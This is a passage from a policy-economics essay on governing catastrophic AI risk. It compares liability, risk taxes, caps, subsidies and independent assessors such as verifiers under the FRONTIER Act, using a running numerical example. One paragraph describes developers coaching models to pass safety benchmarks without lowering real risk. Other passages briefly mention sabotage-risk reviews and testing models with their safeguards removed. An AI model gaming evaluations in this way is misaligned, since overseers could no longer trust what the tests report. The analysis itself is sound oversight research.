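The US government has nevertheless made liability central to its position on AI safety. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent has also refused to give AI companies a "liability shield". *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to." They can, but the threat of liability will lead them to do so only if they think the risk is high.

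On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed an incident, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. A duty to disclose would counter some of the secrecy that liability encourages if it were enforced consistently, but the task force did not say what would happen to developers who ignored it.

The law that the administration wants to rely on has large gaps. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, a classification that would allow stricter rules. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a suit proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, before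 any verdict. That October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits accusing OpenAI of negligence.

AI agents that act on their own raise further problems. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the agent to break in. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. Lawyers also don't know how careful a developer has to be or how courts will divide the blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four parties that could be held liable: the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the business that customized the agent, and the user who gave it the task. A developer that expects to split damages with the other three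 has another reason to give them less weight when deciding how careful to be.

States have filled a few of the gaps. California bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. California and New York also require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These frameworks may give courts a clearer standard than custom does, but a company that underestimates the risk is likely to write a framework that is too weak.

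The main proposals in Congress differ on whether to use negligence or strict liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would use negligence, making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would use strict liability, making developers liable even if they took reasonable care. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would apply strict liability to frontier developers only for catastrophic harm. The AI LEAD Act, summarized by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would apply product liability law to AI systems. A bipartisan House draft, described in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026), would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or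 enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

The Hawley–Murphy approach would probably produce better precautions from a developer that underestimates risk only slightly, provided that courts set the standard using evidence from outside the industry. Trahan's approach would do more to stop a company that is realistic about risk from building something too dangerous. Under either approach, a sufficiently optimistic developer would expect to pay little and would carry on.

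Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports making AI companies liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. The calculations above support that objection. A negligence rule works on an optimistic developer only if someone else has already worked out how dangerous the system is and what precautions it needs. A regulator could do that work before the harm occurs, instead of leaving it to a court afterward.

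## Does a tax on risk depend on what the developer believes?

Once a regulator has worked out how dangerous a system is, it could also charge the developer for that danger. Economists say this would make the developer "internalize" the harm, meaning that it would treat other people's expected losses as its own cost. The effect depends on whose estimate of the risk sets the charge, so the common objection that a charge can internalize only the harm a developer expects may not apply to every "risk tax". People use that name for at least four charges that differ on this point.

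### Four charges, one name

The running example shows the difference, with amounts again in billions of dollars.

A tax that collects 1,000 from a developer whose system does 1,000 of harm, and nothing from anyone else, is liability with the state as plaintiff. The developer weights the payment by its own estimate of the risk, so it spends 2.30 on safety and leaves the same gap of 4.

A tax office could instead ask each developer to report its risk, and charge the reported probability times 1,000. The honest optimist spends 2.30, reports a remaining risk of 0.1% and pays 1, when by the reference estimate it should pay 5. For the project that no precaution makes safer, a realist would owe 50 and the optimist only 10, so the developer that most needs restraint pays less. A dishonest developer can report zero risk and pay nothing, and unless it also faces liability, it then has no reason to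 take any care. Penalties for lying would help with dishonesty, but even if the tax office caught every lie, it would still tax the optimist on its sincere estimate of 1%.

A flat tax is the same whatever the developer believes, because the state sets one charge per model or per unit of computing power used in training. But the charge is also the same however careful the developer is, so it gives the developer no reason to spend more on safety. If the tax is used without liability, the right flat charge in the running example is 50, because the developer spends nothing on safety and the expected harm stays at 50. Projects worth between 4.91 and 50 then never happen, although they would have been worth doing with proper care.

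A flat tax works better on top of full liability. The optimistic developer spends 2.30 on safety and expects a total cost of 3.30, but the true cost is 7.30. A tax of 4.00 closes that gap. The developer then turns down the project worth 6, which is the right decision given how little care it would have taken. However, the tax doesn't change the 2.30 it would spend on safety, so society still misses the gain of 1.09 that the project would have brought with the best precautions.

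Shavell's rule, which taxes the expected harm that nobody sues over, gives the same figure. A developer that estimates the risk at a fifth of its true size behaves like one that expects to be sued after a fifth of harms. The tax should therefore be four fifths of the remaining expected harm of 5, or 4.00.

The right flat charge differs by developer. If a developer underestimates the risk by a factor of *k*, the charge should be *k − 1*, at least for estimates of 0.1% or more. That is zero for a realist, 4 for the optimist and 49 for a developer that puts the starting risk at 0.1%. A uniform charge of 4.00 would make the realist give up good projects worth between 4.91 and 8.91. The right charge also depends on the project. Where no precaution is available, the optimist's charge should be 40, because at 4.00 it would still build the project worth 20.

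Finally, the state can charge for the expected harm as an outside assessor estimates it, and reduce the bill as the assessor verifies more care. If the assessor uses the reference estimate, the tax is 50*e⁻ˣ* and the developer minimizes

*x + p(x)H*

which is the true cost to everyone. The developer's own estimate, *q(x)*, no longer appears. It spends 3.91 on safety because each dollar up to that point saves more than a dollar of tax, then pays a tax of 1, and it goes ahead only if the project is worth more than 4.91. It may go on believing that the starting risk was 1% and that a fair bill would have been 0.2. The tax works anyway.

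| Charge | Safety spending | Total cost by the reference estimate | The developer goes ahead if the project is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax due only after harm | 2.30 | 7.30 | 3.30 |
| Tax on the developer's honest report | 2.30 | 7.30 | 3.30 |
| Tax on a false report of zero, without liability | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Flat charge of 50, without liability | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Flat charge of 4.00, with full liability | 2.30 | 7.30 | 7.30 |
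| Tax on an outside estimate that falls with verified care | 3.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 |

Pricing internalizes only the harms developers expect when the tax is due only after harm or is based on the developer's own report. This is not true of a tax based on an outside estimate of the risk that falls when the developer is verified to have taken more care. Under a flat tax, the developer's beliefs don't change the bill, but they still affect how much care it takes.

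A tax on an outside estimate has another advantage over liability. Shavell points out that a company can often pay a tax on expected harm even when it couldn't pay for the harm itself. A developer with assets of 500 would go bankrupt after a disaster costing 1,000, but it can pay a tax of 1.

### How accurate does the outside estimate have to be?

An assessor can be quite wrong about the risk and still improve on the optimist's care decision. If the assessor put the starting risk at 10%, the developer would spend 4.61, for a total cost of 5.11. If it put the risk at 2.5%, the developer would spend 3.22, for a total cost of 5.22. Both totals are close to the minimum of 4.91. The same errors matter more for the go-ahead decision. If no precaution is available, an assessor that says 2.5% lets through harmful projects worth between 25 and 50, and one that says 10% blocks good projects worth between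 50 and 100.

A harder problem is that the tax doesn't reward care the assessor can't see, such as how seriously engineers take an odd test result. Liability does reward it, but only to the extent that the developer expects harm. This is a reason to keep liability alongside the tax, but the developer then pays for the same expected harm twice. In the running example, with both instruments in place, the optimist would spend 4.09 and a realist 4.61, so the realist, which needed no correction, overspends more. The state could avoid the double payment by compensating victims from the tax revenue and excusing the developer from liability, but it would then lose any unseen care that liability had encouraged.

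### What if developers misjudge the tax itself?

Even a tax based on an accurate outside estimate of risk works only if the developer expects the tax office to collect it. Public finance economists have studied taxes that people misjudge. *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents* (Farhi and Gabaix, 2020) considers buyers who act as if a tax were only a fraction *m* of its true size. If everyone has the same *m*, the best tax is the harm divided by *m*, so buyers who notice half the tax should face twice the usual rate. This is the same formula as the one for larger damages, applied to a tax.

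People differ, however, and the differences reduce the best tax. When each unit of the activity does the same harm whoever is responsible, Farhi and Gabaix find that the best single tax is

*harm × (average of m) ÷ (average of m²)*

They apply this to an online experiment on sales taxes by the economists Dmitry Taubinsky and Alex Rees-Jones, in which shoppers on average took account of only a quarter of the tax. If every shopper had noticed a quarter, the best tax would be four times the harm. But some noticed all of it and others almost none, and with that much variation the best tax is only 1.3 times the harm. A higher tax would do more to restrain inattentive shoppers but would overcharge those who notice it.

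The same formula applies to liability. For the three developers who put the starting risk at 5%, 1% and 0.1%, *m* is 1, 0.2 and 0.02, so the best common damages multiplier is about 1.17, although the second developer needs 5 and the third needs 50. The case for larger damages is therefore weaker than the separate calculations for each developer suggest, because when beliefs vary widely, the best common multiplier barely increases damages above ordinary liability. The formula assumes that developers adjust the scale of an activity smoothly as its price changes, which fits the number of training runs better than a single decision to build.

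A tax bill with a known amount avoids most of this problem, because developers with different beliefs don't have to forecast the payment. They are also likely to notice the bill. In the sales tax experiment, tripling the tax doubled shoppers' average attention to it, from a quarter to a half, and a company's finance department has more reason to notice a billion-dollar tax bill than a shopper has to notice a sales tax.

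But a developer decides how much to spend on safety before it pays the tax, and it may expect to get the tax reduced. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to shape a tax in their favor, through exemptions or a narrow definition of what is taxable, and that they may move their activities to another country. If the developer in the running example expects to pay only half the official tax, it spends 3.22 on safety instead of 3.91. That is still far better than the 2.30 it would spend under liability, but the tax's effect again depends partly on what the developer believes.

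### Limits and subsidies

If developers differ widely in how they perceive a tax, a limit on quantity may work better. Farhi and Gabaix compare the best uniform tax with the best uniform limit. The limit is the same for everyone, even though some people have better uses for the activity than others, while a misperceived tax restrains people according to how much of it they notice. The limit does better when perceptions of the tax vary a lot, the harm is large, behavior responds strongly to price, and people would want similar amounts of the activity if they took full account of the harm.

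Suppose each of the three developers would cut its training by 100 units of computing power if it fully perceived the expected harm. Under Farhi and Gabaix's condition, a common limit then does better than the best common multiplier if the standard deviation of the developers' ideal amounts is less than about 72 units. Large harms and widely differing beliefs are both fairly accurate descriptions of frontier AI, so the result is a serious argument for limits over liability. It is not an argument for limits over a tax that every developer perceives correctly, and it assumes that whoever sets the limit knows the harm.

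If developers could trade their shares of a limit, the outcome would again depend on their beliefs about risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) considers tradable limits as a way to make AI more efficient, not to prevent catastrophes. If developers faced ordinary liability and also had to buy permits for dangerous projects, the optimist would offer up to 10 for a permit to build the project that is worth 20 and that no precaution makes safer. A realist would offer nothing. The number of projects would stay within the limit, but the permits would go to the companies that most underestimated the danger.

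Subsidies could also supplement the tax. Economists normally advise taxing the harmful thing and leaving its substitutes alone, but Farhi and Gabaix show that this advice fails when people differ in how they perceive the tax. In their example, if some drivers notice a fuel tax more than others, the government should also subsidize solar panels. In *Energy Policy with Externalities and Internalities*, Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky (2014) find that people who undervalue energy costs when they buy cars or appliances also respond less to energy taxes, so the best policy tends to combine a tax below the damage done with a larger subsidy for efficient products.

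The equivalent for AI would be to subsidize safety. If the state paid 80% of the optimist's safety costs and kept full liability, the optimist would spend 3.91 on safety, which is the right amount. But it would expect the whole project to cost it only 0.98, so it would go ahead with almost any project. The state would have to add a flat charge of 3.93 to correct that. A realist with the same subsidy would spend 5.52, which is too much. Any company would also have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

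### Optimism about profits and the developer's own losses

A perfect tax on harm to outsiders doesn't correct a developer's other mistakes. Suppose a developer faces the correct tax of 50 on a project that no precaution can make safer. The project is worth 20, but the developer thinks it is worth 60. It goes ahead because it expects to gain 10 after the tax, but the expected result is a net loss of 30. The winner's curse applies here too, since the company that most overestimates the profits is the most willing to pay the tax.

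In theory, the developer's investors bear that loss, because the tax covers the expected harm to everyone else. But the tax raises 50 and the disaster would cost 1,000. If the government taxed many small, independent risks, it could compensate the victims from the revenue. With one enormous risk, it has 50 left over if the disaster doesn't happen and is 950 short if it does.

A developer may also underestimate what a disaster would cost the company itself, for instance in lost customers and ruined equipment. If those losses would be 200 in the running example, a developer facing the correct tax on outside harm spends 3.95 on safety instead of the optimal 4.09, a difference that hardly matters. But for the project that no precaution makes safer, the developer counts only 2 of its own expected losses instead of 10, so it wrongly goes ahead if the project is worth between 52 and 60.

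A tax on harm to others can also reduce the harm that people mistakenly do to themselves, which economists call an "internality." Allcott and colleagues call this benefit the "internality dividend," and their simulations of the car market suggest it could more than double the gains from a carbon tax. The optimistic developer in the running example would also receive this dividend. Without a tax or liability, it would spend 0.69 on safety to protect itself and face expected losses of 5. With the tax, those losses fall to 0.19, and by the reference estimate the developer comes out 0.59 ahead even after paying for the extra safety and the tax.

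The state could raise the tax further to cover the developer's remaining mistakes about the risk to itself, but the case for this is weaker than for protecting outsiders, because investors chose to take the risk. Farhi and Gabaix acknowledge that governments may not understand people's motives and constraints well enough to correct their mistakes. Optimism also does not always call for a stricter rule. *Prudential Policy with Distorted Beliefs* (Davila and Walther, 2023) finds that limits on borrowing should be tighter when lenders are optimistic but looser when shareholders are.

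### Proposals to tax AI

Most of the AI taxes under discussion in the United States have little to do with catastrophic risk. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, review possible taxes on replacing workers, on data centers' electricity, and on tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies bill by. They also describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund.

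*Position* (2026) recommends the token tax mainly as a response to economic risks such as the loss of government revenue. As a risk tax, it has two weaknesses. Wamhoff and colleagues note that each company defines its own tokens, so the taxpayer would control the measure being taxed, much as it would under a tax on self-reported risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that taxing each use of a model discourages ordinary, low-risk uses and does not tax the training of new models.

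In a report for a hackathon on slowing progress toward artificial general intelligence, Sammet and Wale proposed taxing training directly. The tax base would be the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) multiplied by the amount of training data, with an exemption for small models. At the rate in their worked example, a developer would pay $1 billion for a model the size of GPT-3, about 200 times what they give as the cost of training it. They chose the rate as a deterrent and didn't derive it from an estimate of expected harm.

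Sammet and Wale chose a tax proportional to a model's parameter count, which stays high even if smaller models turn out to be dangerous. Suppose the state sets a prohibitive fee of $1 trillion for a model large enough to be dangerous, and then someone finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with half the parameters. The fee for the smaller model would still be $500 billion. Under a formula that rises steeply near the expected danger point, it might be almost nothing. A proportional tax is therefore safer when nobody knows how large a model must be to be dangerous, although it also falls on a larger number of harmless models.

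One reader objected that the first company to reach a new level of AI capability adds most of the risk, whereas with carbon emissions, a thousand drivers do about a thousand times the damage of one. A tax on size would charge later companies just as much as the first. The economist Brian Albrecht's more basic objection, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, is that computing power may benefit others, for example because companies learn from one another's training, in which case the right corrective tax could be a subsidy. That argument would be strong if the only harms were small, but with an expected harm of 50, the benefits to others would have to be very large to offset that harm.

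Other proposals would make the rate depend on how harmful a system is. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests a tax equal to revenue multiplied by a measure of misalignment, from 0 for a system that serves humanity's wishes perfectly to 1 for one that doesn't serve them at all. The tax could take all of a project's revenue but no more, however much harm the system might do. If a project earns 20 and the measure is 0.5, the tax is 10, even if the expected harm is 50.

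*Boden Lecture* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes taxing income instead. An AI program would become a legal person and pay its own income tax, at a rate that depends on an "objective assessment" of its harmfulness. Countries would collect the tax according to where the program's users are. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025), a lecture on the same idea, compares the assessment to the ratings that investors use to judge companies' social and environmental conduct. One index might count a model's fabricated answers, and another the copyrighted material in its training data. Avi-Yonah gives no numerical rate and limits the proposal to existing AI, leaving out systems as capable as humans.

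This is close to a tax on an outside estimate of risk, but it has two drawbacks for catastrophic risks. A dangerous program that makes no profit would owe no tax. The plan also relies on companies putting each program in a separate corporation to limit their liability, as Avi-Yonah says companies did with asbestos. Victims of a trillion-dollar harm would then be suing a corporation with few assets. The plan would therefore weaken the incentives that liability creates, and the tax would have to make up for them.

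Faivre and Cen discuss taxing the unusually high profits of companies that build large models, but note that such a tax doesn't put a price on particular harms. They also consider lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, which would reward care directly, but they worry that companies would learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk. In the running example, suppose a developer can spend 0.5 on coaching its model for the tests, which cuts the measured risk to a tenth but leaves the real risk unchanged. It would then spend only 1.61 on real safety and pay a tax of 1. The expected harm would be 10, twice what the optimist leaves under ordinary liability. Even a developer that knew the true risk would have a financial reason to coach its model.

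## Can independent risk assessment replace the developer's estimate?

A tax on expected harm corrects an optimistic developer only if someone else estimates the risk. But an estimate has little effect by itself. Suppose an assessor tells the developer in the running example that the starting risk is 5%, five times its own figure. If the developer disagrees and faces no consequences based on the estimate, it still spends $2.30 billion on safety and still builds the project worth $20 billion that no precaution makes safer.

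### How an assessment changes what a developer does

An assessor might persuade the developer to revise its estimate. As calculated earlier, a developer that gives the outside figure as much weight as its own takes close to the best level of care. But the radon experiment suggests that people resist accurate numbers about themselves, and a company with many experts of its own may see little reason to defer to an outsider.

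A charge based on the assessor's figure works even if the developer disagrees with it, as the tax in the previous section did, and so does a condition on release. If the developer may not release a system until the assessor puts the remaining expected harm at 1 or less, it has to spend 3.91 on precautions before release, and it can never release the system that no precaution makes safer.

Publishing the assessor's estimate influences the developer through the reactions of customers, investors and employees. Suppose the developer faces full liability and also loses 0.30 in sales and recruitment for every 1 of expected harm that the assessor reports. It spends 3.22 on safety and drops the project worth 20, because it expects to lose 15 from the publicity on top of 10 in damages. The loss would have to be 0.80 for every 1 of reported harm to raise the developer's care to the best level. A reaction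 that strong is unlikely if most of the people in danger are not the developer's customers.

The effect of an independent assessment in court depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the developer already owes damages for all the harm, so the assessor's report doesn't increase what it owes. Under negligence, the report can help a court decide which precautions the developer should have taken. It also makes it harder for the developer to claim that it sincerely believed the risk was 1%, which could lead to punitive damages. If the developer therefore expected to pay twice as much in damages, it would spend the required 3.91. But a developer that put the risk at 0.1% would still ignore the requirement, because it multiplies any award by its own estimate of the risk. If assessments are voluntary, a developer that fears lawsuits may avoid commissioning one.

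### What assessors do now

Capability tests are the most familiar kind of assessment. Testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system. They need access to the model, preferably without its usual safeguards, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. The results show what a model can do, but not how likely it is to do it or how likely someone is to misuse it. An assessor would have to estimate those probabilities before a tax office could use the results.

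Other assessors review a company's own argument that a system is safe. Anthropic, for example, wrote a detailed report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4 model and asked METR, which evaluates AI systems, for an independent review. A reviewer needs the internal evidence behind the argument and has to trust that the company left out nothing important.

Auditors compare what a company does with what it promised, so they need its records and access to its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for more rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. Outsiders can judge the promises themselves without this access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

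Embedded evaluators have the most access. In the plan Amodei announced in September, they work inside the company with access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. They could notice an odd test result that never appears in a published report.

Some assessors can work without the developer's invitation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends legal "safe harbors" for third-party evaluators, so that they can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. The developer doesn't pick these evaluators, which makes them more independent, but they are likely to see much less of what happens inside the company than assessors it invites.

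Much of this work doesn't replace the developer's estimate. Suppose the optimist commits in its safety framework to spending 2.30. An auditor can confirm that it spent the full amount, but the remaining gap is still 4. To close the gap, an assessor has to judge whether the commitment was adequate, which requires an independent view of the risk.

### Rules and proposals in late 2026

The law already requires developers to assess risk, but mostly lets them do it themselves. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic's proposal would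 also require developers to engage independent evaluators regularly. The full framework, released in June (Anthropic 2026), would make developers accountable to the government.

In November, Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models. The models would undergo tests and audits, and evaluators would work inside each company. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors largely without human help. Finally, the most advanced AI as a whole would progress at a controlled pace.

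Risk assessment requirements would do little to correct developers' optimism if each developer wrote its own assessment and nobody checked it. Testing, auditing and embedded evaluators could provide that check. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. A speed limit would apply to developers whatever they believed about the risk, though someone would still have to decide how strict to make it.

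Amodei also wants regulation to leave existing liability law intact, so that a company couldn't escape liability just by complying with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and adds that liability alone can't ensure safety because the incentives are misaligned. But he objects that Amodei gives no argument for the claim that careful work can make the risks very small, and he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. If Mowshowitz is right, an assessor that compared each company with the most careful one would still approve too much.

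The most detailed plan for outside assessment is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026). Its strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, and the developer would publish a redacted copy.

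The verifier would have to judge whether the developer follows its own framework and whether its safety measures are adequate. Under the bill, measures are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of the harm. In the running example, that test would correct the decision about whether to go ahead, but not the decision about how much to spend on precautions. A verifier with the reference estimate would reject a project worth 20 if it carried an unavoidable expected harm of 50. If precautions could reduce the risk, the same verifier would approve a project worth 20 after the optimist had spent 2.30 on them, because the remaining expected harm would be only 5. It would have no grounds to demand the further 1.61 of spending that would cut the expected harm to 1.

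The consequences of a bad report are also limited. The developer would have to explain what it planned to do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would give an opinion on the plan. The bill's fines of up to $1 million a day are for offenses such as refusing access or misrepresenting the findings. Even if regulators could fine a developer $1 million a day for ignoring a verifier's advice, the fines would take 27 years to reach the $10 billion that the optimist expects to gain from the project worth 20. A verifier that found an "imminent" catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. For less immediate dangers, the bill relies mainly on publication.

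CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill. Others in the industry disliked the verifier rules in an earlier draft, and a critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called them an "aggressive auditing regime." The bill would also prevent states from adding their own rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

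A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the government assess the risk. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

No such federal law exists yet. Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) found in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Stanton (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026) thinks its prospects could improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

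### Who picks and pays the assessor?

An assessor that depends on the developer for work has a reason to share its optimism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection to Amodei's September plan. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If embedded evaluators earn much less for similar work, Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in Anthropic. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. The essay also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to be a check on Anthropic and no authority the company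 couldn't revoke.

A field experiment in India shows how much it can matter who pays the auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Some factories paid their auditors less than the measurements cost to take. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new audit system and kept the rest under the old one.

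Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of about $900, compared with the average of about $480 that factories under the old system reported paying. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

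Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems at once and reported more pollution in the factories under the new one. This suggests that the incentives, and not just a better choice of auditors, changed the reports.

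Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of it came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because accurate reports changed the behavior of factories that expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator ordered a factory's power cut off, or threatened closure, in fewer than 10% of cases in which a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases in which it was over ten times the limit.

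Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package and couldn't separate their effects. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They followed the factories for only about two years, and they warn that auditors and engineers might eventually have colluded.

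Gujarat already had safeguards under the old system. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. They could lose their certificates for filing false reports. The FRONTIER Act relies on similar protections. It would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and it would bar developers from tying an auditor's pay to the results of a separate annual compliance audit. But the developer would still choose its verifier and presumably pay it.

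A developer that can choose its verifier gains an advantage even when every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers independently estimate the risk of the project worth 20. The actual risk is 5%, but each verifier is equally likely to estimate 15% or 1.7%. A verifier that estimates 1.7% approves the project, because the expected harm is then about 17, less than the project's value. If a regulator assigns the verifier at random, the project has a 50% chance of approval. If the developer can learn all five estimates and choose the verifier with the lowest, the chance is 97%.

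The bill would partly offset this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes can improve their methods faster than lawmakers can write rules. But when disasters are rare, the outcomes come too late to discipline verifiers. As the earlier calculation showed, even a lenient verifier would probably oversee ten projects without a disaster. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over the catastrophes they fail to prevent.

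The Commerce Department could also order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. Doing so at random, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would give verifiers a stronger reason to be accurate. Congress could go further by having the department assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. Annual rotation might be wasteful with few qualified assessors, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy because a second team can't check an estimated probability of catastrophe by repeating a measurement, as it can with a capability test.

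### When is an outside estimate worse than the developer's?

The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to, but an AI assessor may be honest and still be wrong. Steven Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability and regulation depended partly on who knows more about a risk, and developers usually know their own systems best. Replacing a developer's biased estimate with one from an outsider who knows too little about the system could make decisions worse.

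The earlier formula for the cost of an underestimate extends to errors in either direction. If the developer has to take the level of care that would be best for a starting risk of *r* times the reference estimate, and *r* is at least 0.02, the total cost exceeds the minimum by

*ln r + 1/r − 1*

For estimates five times too low and five times too high, this gives the same 2.39 and 0.81 as before. If an assessor is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of *f*, the logarithms cancel and the average loss is

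*(f + 1/f)/2 − 1*

This is below the optimist's loss of 2.39 as long as *f* is less than about 6.6.

| Size of the assessor's error | Loss if too low | Loss if too high | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Factor of 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Factor of 5 | 2.39 | 0.81 | 1.60 |
| Factor of 6.6 | 3.71 | 1.04 | 2.38 |
| Factor of 10 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 4.05 |

An assessor whose estimates are as far off as the developer's still does better, because half of its errors are overestimates, which cause smaller losses. A second assessor helps further if its errors are independent of the first's. When each is wrong by a factor of three, half the time one is too high and the other too low. In those cases the geometric mean of their estimates is exactly right, so the average loss falls from 0.67 to 0.33. If both rely on the same tests or company documents, they will tend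 to make the same mistake, and the second will help less.

An outside estimate can be accurate enough to set the level of care but too crude to decide which projects go ahead, because an assessor can wrongly block good projects as well as let through bad ones. For projects that no precaution makes safer, the assessor does better than the optimistic developer only if its estimate is off by less than a factor of about 2, assuming project values are evenly spread. The limit rises to about 3.3 if low-value projects are more common, with as many worth 10 to 20 as 20 to 40.

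Nobody has measured how accurate assessors of catastrophic AI risk are, but the disagreement among forecasters suggests that their errors may be large. The two groups that put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of 167. Even if the true chance were the geometric mean of their estimates, each group would be off by a factor of about 13. In the running example, an assessor with errors that large would lose 5.49 on average, more than twice as much as the optimist. But those forecasters were judging the future of AI in general, and an assessor who has tested a particular system and read the company's internal reports should be able to do better.

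The assessor's access matters most when projects differ in danger and only the developer can tell them apart. Suppose half of a developer's projects carry a 10% starting risk and the other half are harmless. The assessor can't distinguish them, so it uses the correct average of 5% and requires 3.91 of safety spending on each. This loses 0.31 on each dangerous project and wastes 3.91 on each harmless one, for an average loss of 2.11. The developer knows which projects are dangerous but underestimates their risk fivefold. If it chooses its own safety spending under full liability, the loss is 2.39 on each dangerous project and nothing on the harmless ones. The average loss is then 1.20, lower than under the assessor's rule, even though the developer's estimate is biased and the assessor's is right on average.

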